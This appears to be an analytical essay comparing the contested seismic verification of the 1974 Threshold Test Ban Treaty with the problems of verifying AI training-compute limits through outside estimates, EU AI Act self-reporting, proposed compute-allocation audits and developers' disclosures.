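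Measurement error had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Nixon's arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the figure because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could readily have monitored any of these limits. The limit took effect only in 1976, so the United States and the Soviet Union had almost two years to test bigger warheads first. The American prototypes had yields about two to seven times the limit.

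### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest, called P waves, pass through the Earth's interior and reach stations all over the world. A seismologist measures the height of the wave and the time that one cycle takes, and calculates

magnitude = log (height ÷ cycle time) + distance correction

The average over many stations then gives the yield through a second formula:

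magnitude = a + b × log (yield) + site correction

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. The United States had such data only from its own tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara.

Nevada was a poor model for the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the rock under Kazakhstan is old and cold and transmits the wave strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and an analyst who ignores the difference will overestimate the yield of Soviet tests there.

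The difference comes to about 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude. The US government classified its values of a and b, but a formula in the study for another kind of wave has a slope of about 0.76 near 150 kilotons. If b is similar for P waves, leaving out a correction of 0.35 multiplies the estimated yield by

10^(0.35 ÷ 0.76) = 2.9

A legal 150-kiloton test would then look like a test of about 430 kilotons. American scientists had already seen this kind of error in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton US test in Alaska.

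More stations would not have helped, because analysts put all the readings through the same formula. Outsiders probably overestimated the compute behind the Claude models in much the same way, by assuming that Anthropic trained as inefficiently as other developers.

### The disputed violations

When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre started to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a site correction. It recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

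Applying only half of a 0.35 correction would still leave estimates 1.7 times too high, so a 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 250 kilotons. The panel's caution had the same effect as lowering the yield that would raise an alarm, but because it was built into the estimates, an official reading them could easily miss it.

From 1981 the executive branch repeatedly charged the Soviet Union with "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) described Soviet violations as established fact. The suspicion came partly from a marked increase in the size of the largest tests in Kazakhstan about two years after the treaty was signed. Jack Anderson's Washington Post column *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats on Test Ban* (1982) reported that American scientists had secretly changed their calibration in 1978, in effect doubling the size of the tests they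 would regard as legal. Soviet tests then doubled in size too, and intelligence experts suspected a leak. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions more mundane explanations, such as that the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site.

Seismologists outside the government checked the yields with surface waves, which travel along the Earth's crust and largely bypass the hot rock. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984), a paper from Columbia University, found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect of a country testing right up to the limit. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh blamed incorrect claims of cheating on the neglect of geology. The Columbia seismologist Lynn Sykes argued in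 *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) that compliance had restrained Soviet warhead development.

The government increased its correction several times. In January 1986 the CIA adopted a new method that lowered estimates of Soviet yields by about 20% (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon*). Analysts who had estimated a test at 188 kilotons would now estimate it at 150. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, opposed the change, arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests at all. Some tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but seismologists generally thought the excess was within the measurement error.

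By 1988 the alleged Soviet violations looked few and small. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have best estimates above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. With a correction of 0.35, estimates for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986 averaged 153 kilotons from P waves alone and 150 when seismologists included surface waves where they could. Including surface waves also lowered the highest estimate from 176 to 161 kilotons.

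The US government kept accusing the Soviet Union of likely violations after most of the evidence for them had fallen away. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the case for likely violations had grown stronger. When asked why, the director said that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. The director was treating a wide margin of error as evidence of guilt, when it was a reason to withhold judgement. In its 1990 report, the government made only the weaker claim that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the threshold.

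### What a factor of two would have let through

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield.

The Office of Technology Assessment states its error factors for a 95% interval. The table converts them to the 90% interval used for the other error factors in this comparison. As with training runs, a test exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of exceeding the alarm line and triggering a false alarm.

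| Method | Factor at 95% | Factor at 90% | Alarm line | Yield caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as officials usually described it | 2 | 1.8 | 270 kilotons | 480 kilotons |
| Several kinds of seismic wave combined | 1.5 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 210 to 220 | 300 to 330 |
| Combined seismic waves, calibrated test site | 1.3 | 1.25 | 190 | 230 |
| CORRTEX | 1.3 | 1.25 | 190 | 230 |

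Calibrated seismology could therefore match the on-site method. The study uses the analogy of a speed limit to reach a similar threshold for suspecting a violation. Police enforcing a limit of 55 miles an hour do not ticket drivers at 58.7, but they do above 65. By that standard, a measured yield of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation.

Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have had a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that this badly misreads the statistics. If the uncertainty is a factor of two at 95 percent confidence, a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The chance that two such tests would both measure that low is about one in 1,600.

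Those odds somewhat overstate the chance of detection. As the study acknowledges, a test escapes if its reading falls below the alarm line, even if that reading is above 150 kilotons. With the line at 270 kilotons, a single 300-kiloton test would escape about 38% of the time. Three such tests would all escape only about 5% of the time, if their errors were independent. The study is therefore right that a country could not confidently run a programme of such tests, but a country that needed only one might take the chance.

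A country that wants to exceed the limit cannot rely on random error, which may make a 200-kiloton test look like 250. It could exploit a bias if it knew that its tests always looked too small. American estimates were biased in the other direction, making Soviet tests look too large, so the Soviet Union could not exploit them in this way.

The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because they thought the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating within it. They expected to notice sustained testing above the limit, and reasoned that an occasional larger test would be worth much less to the Soviet Union than the tests the treaty prevented. The rush of large tests before 1976 made the uncertainty easier to accept, since each side assumed the other already had the data for its next warheads. The Pentagon later disagreed, arguing that an illegal test of 300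 to 450 kilotons could be militarily useful because most Soviet intercontinental missiles by then carried warheads in the 500-kiloton range.

The standard of proof also changed. In 1974 seismologists could estimate yields to within a factor of two, and officials considered that adequate. Once CORRTEX was available, the acceptable uncertainty became a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that many people thought officials chose that number because CORRTEX could achieve it. The office would prefer governments to decide how much cheating matters before they choose an instrument.

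### One or two breaches a year

In talks in 1974 and 1976, the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could still ask for consultations about them. The text of the understanding, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, does not quantify "slight".

This allowance was made because nobody can predict the yield of a new weapon exactly, so a country could aim below 150 kilotons and overshoot. The allowance did not cover the monitors' measurement errors, which were a larger problem. If the Soviet Union had fired 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, a monitor with factor-of-two uncertainty would have had a 92% chance of measuring at least one of them at 225 kilotons or more. The understanding at least gave the two sides a way to discuss such a reading before anyone called it cheating.

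An AI developer would need the first kind of allowance less, because it can count operations during a training run and stop at the limit, whereas nobody can stop a nuclear explosion at 150 kilotons. Unintended breaches would more likely come from disagreements over what to count, such as the operations used to generate synthetic data or fine-tune a model. The kiloton was slightly ambiguous too, because scientists had not agreed how quickly a bomb must release energy for that energy to count towards the yield.

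### Calibration and the 1990 protocol

The treaty's original protocol included a way to correct the bias. After ratification, each side would hand over geological data and the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct part of its test sites, so that seismologists could fit a separate formula to each area. But the Senate withheld its consent, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. Without ratification, the data that would have improved the measurements stayed secret until the two sides exchanged it in June 1988.

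The original protocol also gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported. A country that planned to cheat could have understated the yields of its calibration tests, which would have made all its later tests look smaller too. The Office of Technology Assessment thought CORRTEX would be useful for checking those yields. Foreign technicians could use it to confirm the yields of a few calibration tests, and seismic stations could then measure later tests without the technicians.

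CORRTEX had serious drawbacks for routine monitoring. For a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable shifted the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The host country also had to announce the test and admit a foreign crew, so the method could not detect a secret explosion. Van der Vink and Paine argue that some American officials saw these drawbacks as an advantage, because arguing about CORRTEX would delay a complete test ban. Both writers had a stake in the matter (one worked for a seismology consortium, the other for an environmental group with its own monitoring project in the Soviet Union), but they quote a former Pentagon official who described the same motive.

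In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site. CORRTEX, the method the United States preferred, measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty. If 140 was right, the highest CORRTEX reading was 16% too high, well within the method's stated error. A monitor that treated every reading above 150 as a violation would have concluded from the CORRTEX readings that the United States had broken the treaty.

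A Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests the following year. Van der Vink and Paine could compare four of these yields with seismic measurements from Norway, and all four agreed to within a factor of 1.3. The sample is small, but the Norwegian stations were far from Kazakhstan and recorded only weak signals.

The two governments agreed on new protocols in June 1990. The Arms Control Association lists the resulting verification methods as seismic monitoring, on-site inspection and hydrodynamic measurement, which includes CORRTEX. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

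### How far training runs resemble tests

An AI agreement could also use calibration. Each developer would disclose the training compute of several finished models, and inspectors would check the figures against the developer's records. Outside estimators would then learn how much their methods overestimate or underestimate that developer's training compute. One developer's figures would not necessarily improve estimates for another, just as figures from nuclear tests in Nevada did not help estimate the yields of tests in Kazakhstan.

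Corrections to estimates of AI compute would not last as long, though, as corrections for the rock under Kazakhstan, which stays the same from one decade to the next. Training methods improve so quickly that developers would have to keep supplying new figures.

Seismologists also had far more events to work with. They could examine over 200 Soviet tests and see that the largest clustered near 150 kilotons, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered this overall pattern a better guide to compliance than any single test. An AI developer may train only a few frontier models a year, so if its largest run appears to be twice the limit, there may be no similar runs to compare it with.

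Tolerating small overshoots makes more sense for a low compute limit such as MIRI's than for a ban at 10^27 FLOP, a scale at which no one has experience. A run at twice MIRI's limit would teach a developer little, just as a 300-kiloton test would have taught the Soviet Union little that it had not learned before 1976.

The biggest difference is that a large nuclear explosion is easy to detect. Seismic stations around the world pick up any underground test of 150 kilotons and can tell it from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about the size of tests that both knew had happened. A secret training run produces no seismic signal, so outsiders might not know there was anything to estimate, and a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 would not help them.

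A covert run is more like a small, muffled test. Firing a bomb inside a large underground cavity could reduce its seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70. Nearly all the experts consulted by the Office of Technology Assessment thought seismologists could still monitor a limit of 10 kilotons. Most thought they could monitor a limit of around 5, but only with a network of stations inside the Soviet Union and strict rules against muffling. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, the study found no convincing evidence that anyone could reliably tell a muffled test from the many small earthquakes and industrial blasts. The low compute limits in MIRI's draft raise the same difficulty, because they forbid runs that need very little hardware.

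For nuclear tests, the study suggested starting with a limit that monitors could already check, such as 10 kilotons, while building the network needed for a much lower one. Governments would then reduce the limit as the network proved reliable. An AI agreement could follow the same order, but waiting would be riskier because models trained just under a fixed compute limit would become more capable every year, while the power of a 10-kiloton bomb stays the same.

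## Developers' own records: the European Union's margin and a proposed audit

A developer knows how many chips it used for a training run and how long the run took, so its records can replace most of the guesses behind an outside estimate. The European Union accepts a developer's own figure for training compute if the developer judges it accurate to within 30%. An audit of all of a company's computing work, proposed in November 2026, would have an error of about 6%, according to the proposal. But these methods work only if the inspected party allows access, which was also true of the cable used to measure nuclear tests on site.

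### The European Union's 30% margin

Once a model passes the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer should work out whether a model has crossed the threshold. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

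Developers may use any method of estimation if they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must write down their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this much error partly because developers must make the estimate after they have set aside the chips but before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the developer must keep track of the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it.

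Any developer with basic records can meet a 30% margin. If it knows its chip count and training time exactly but never measured utilisation, it can assume 40% utilisation and stay within the margin across the usual range. The Commission's own worked examples assume 50%, which would miss the margin if actual utilisation were 30%. A developer that kept proper logs should do much better. The two estimates for Llama 2-70B differed by only 9%.

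The Commission doesn't state a confidence level for its 30% margin. If it works like a 90% interval, the error factor is between 1.3 and 1.4, and a monitor with estimates this good would have a 95% chance of catching a run at about twice the threshold. With Epoch AI's best grade of outside estimate, the run would have to be at nine times the threshold for the same chance of detection.

Models very close to the threshold would still be in doubt. If DeepSeek reported Epoch AI's figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a 30% margin, the true total could be from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. That uncertainty would matter a lot under a treaty ban, but it matters little under the AI Act, because crossing the threshold only brings extra duties and a developer can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. A treaty body could reduce the doubt by asking for a second figure after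 the training run, when the developer no longer has to forecast the total.

The margin also allows only for honest mistakes. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose, at every step, the reasonable assumption that gave the lower estimate, which would bias its total downwards. The Commission could at least examine the written assumptions.

The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk without a notification, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can fine a developer that failed to give a required notification. An outside estimate could prompt such a step, but there seems to be no public case in which the Commission or any other authority has classified a model based on one.

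### What counts towards the total

When the records are good, the definition of training compute can matter more than the measurement. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and what to exclude.

| Developers count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and fine-tuning | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests |
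| Generating private synthetic data, including any they discard | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training any existing weights that they build into the model | Training a larger "parent" model whose abilities they distil into this one |
| | Training reward models |
| | Experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It must also count compute used after release, because the Commission treats any later development by the same developer as part of the same model. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP therefore crosses the threshold if its developer later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

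Two rules can give very different totals for a distilled model. In the earlier example of a small model trained on a larger one's output, Anthony Aguirre's proposed treaty rule gave a total of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The EU's rule counts 2 × 10^26 FLOP for the small model, plus whatever the large model used to write the training text. The totals could differ by a factor of about five without any measurement error.

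Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities of this kind create loopholes. They want accounting standards that are harder to game, work the same way in different countries and do not discourage developers from reducing risks. The EU's exemption for evaluations fits the last aim, since a developer can test a model as much as it likes without moving closer to the threshold. The exemption for parent models is harder to defend in a treaty, because a developer could pass on much of the benefit of a very large run to a model with a small official compute total.

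### An audit of every computing job

A limit on single training runs does not cover the many smaller research jobs that Jared Kaplan described. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making its models more capable. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. In a blog post presenting the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

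The company would first log every job it runs. Each entry would give the chip-hours and type of chip and, depending on the kind of job, who started it, which model, code or data it used and which other jobs it triggered. The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and estimate how much of its hardware stood idle. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the result.

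In Dean and Larsen's example, a company puts 66% of its compute into capabilities before it slows down and 20% afterward. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers.

Dean and Larsen think this basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. It starts from the company's own logs and its own sorting of the work. Without a cap, a company has little to gain by misstating how it uses its chips. Under a cap, it could do more capability research by recording some of that work as something else. Executives could lie, staff could deceive the executives, or the company could follow the wording of the definitions while defeating their purpose. Dean and Larsen would therefore like companies to report the figures in financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers much more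 carefully themselves.

The 6% is Larsen and Dean's estimate of the error that would remain after auditors took further measures against misreporting, even with the company under strong pressure to cheat. Nobody has yet carried out such an audit, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. Even with perfect logs, two honest auditors could disagree about what counts as capability work, which Larsen and Dean find hard to define precisely. Their definition would include anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety.

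If the error is 6% of the company's entire compute, a company that reports 15% could be at 21%. If the 6% is a 90% interval, an auditor who wanted to protect honest companies at the cap would flag only results above 21%, and would have a 95% chance of catching a company at 27%. A company at 27% would be using less than half of the 66% in the example. The audit could therefore confirm that a company had cut back a great deal, even if it could not confirm that the company was exactly at the cap.

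The proposed audit would be far less useful for enforcing a ban on large runs. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could put 6% of them into a secret run and reach 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The world chip count has the same weakness. Auditors checking a single model would do better to add up the jobs behind it. The logs would help because the entry for a research job records which other jobs it started, but auditors would still need the utilisation to convert chip-hours into operations.

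Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the auditor two tasks. The first is to confirm that the compute the auditor can see went where the company said it did, and the second is to confirm that the company is not using compute the auditor cannot see. A log of declared chips helps only with the first. The second requires an inventory of the company's chips and rental contracts and a way to find undeclared sites, though satellites are poor at finding small ones.

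*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong forum post, makes a similar objection to relying on totals. Its author expects that verifying only a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and serving users, would not be enough to stop covert development. Dean and Larsen's logs contain much more than those totals, but the auditors would need permission to read them.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

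Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind without an audit. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported three kinds of measurement, including how the company allocates its compute. The figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12%.

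Dean and Larsen give a very similar example. Their imaginary company spends 4% of its total compute on research that does not improve capabilities and 64% on research that does, so the first share is about 6% of its research compute. An audit error of 6% of all compute would be larger than the entire safety share. An audit with that error could show that most of the research compute went to capabilities, but not whether the company had doubled its safety work or dropped it.

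IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute does not measure the total effort spent on it. The article also says that, to measure the share of research that AI carries out, Anthropic gathered about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI had done them, and had a separate Claude model grade the results. Auditors will probably also need AI to sort millions of computing jobs. If they used the developer's own model, any bias in it would affect both the company's figures and the check on them.

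One week is also a small sample, and a company can choose which week to publish. Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators, who would also monitor these measurements, and that would help with both problems. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

Anthropic's IPO filing covers a longer period. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. The filing breaks down spending, whereas Dean and Larsen want a breakdown of chip-hours, but it already carries the legal liability they recommend.

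### Assurance against secrecy

American companies might accept auditors in their computing logs if the main risk were that a competitor learned something, but two rival states would have more to fear. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay for the national security website War on the Rocks, considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, utilisation, network traffic and the training work itself. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

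Daley argues that improving one part of verification can therefore make another part worse. When a state that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive access and increases the fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily break the cycle, because it also lets a monitor infer more secrets from the same data, including data stored years before. Even if a laboratory disclosed only its total compute use each fortnight, a monitor might be able to infer how often it runs experiments.

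How much proof a government wants is partly a political choice. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

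*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines whether states could verify AI agreements despite this trade-off. It deliberately makes the task hard by assuming that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that training methods may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. Under these assumptions, Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules about computations in data centres today, but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

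Under one proposed scheme, states would install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in their data centres. They would also build a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could analyse confidential records without exposing them. An inspector might then learn that a run had stayed below 10^26 FLOP without seeing the code or the data.

If it works, this is a good answer to the first half of Daley's cycle. Daley asks for a similar property, "filterability", which lets the inspected state confirm what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that anyone could do the same for a whole regime facing a hostile state. Harack and colleagues' conclusion is also a forecast, about hardware that states have not yet installed. No hardware can settle the other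 half of the cycle, which is how much remaining doubt Washington or Beijing should accept.

The scheme also reaches only the data centres that have the hardware, so a violator could still train a model across small undeclared sites.

### Checking declarations from outside

Harack and colleagues expect methods that need no cooperation, such as satellite images and intelligence, to show only roughly what another state is doing. That can still be enough to test a declaration. An outside estimate is more useful when there is an official number to compare it with. The developer also has much less control over an outside estimate than over its own logs.

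Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the computing capacity that five large developers use, including what they rent from cloud companies. If one of them declared 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the outside estimate had an error factor of 1.5, about the same as most of Epoch's chip sales figures, a monitor could challenge the declaration if the estimate exceeded 750,000. The developer would have to be using about 1.1 million, more than twice what it declared, to face a 95% chance of a challenge. It would have difficulty explaining a violation that large as a counting error.

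Spending provides another rough check. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an H100, Anthropic's $8.9 billion would have paid for about a million of them running continuously for six months. If the company had declared 300,000, it would have been paying almost $7 an hour for each, and an inspector could reasonably ask why. The bill might include other equipment, or the company might have more chips than it declared. The nearly $10 billion that Josh You of Epoch AI reported for the third quarter is more than twice the quarterly average for the first half, so an inspector could also question a declared stock of chips that had not grown since the spring.

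An auditor could use the same filing to detect a false statement about how a company divides its compute. A company that told investors that less than a third of its spending went to serving customers would have difficulty persuading an auditor that serving them took 51% of its compute over the same months. Dean and Larsen use the 51% figure in their example of a company that has cut back.

A very imprecise estimate of a single training run can be good enough if it is far above the threshold. Epoch AI's interval for Grok 4 is very wide, but even its low end, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's threshold. If a developer released a model in Europe today with the same outside estimate and did not notify the Commission, the Commission would have good reason to ask for the training records.
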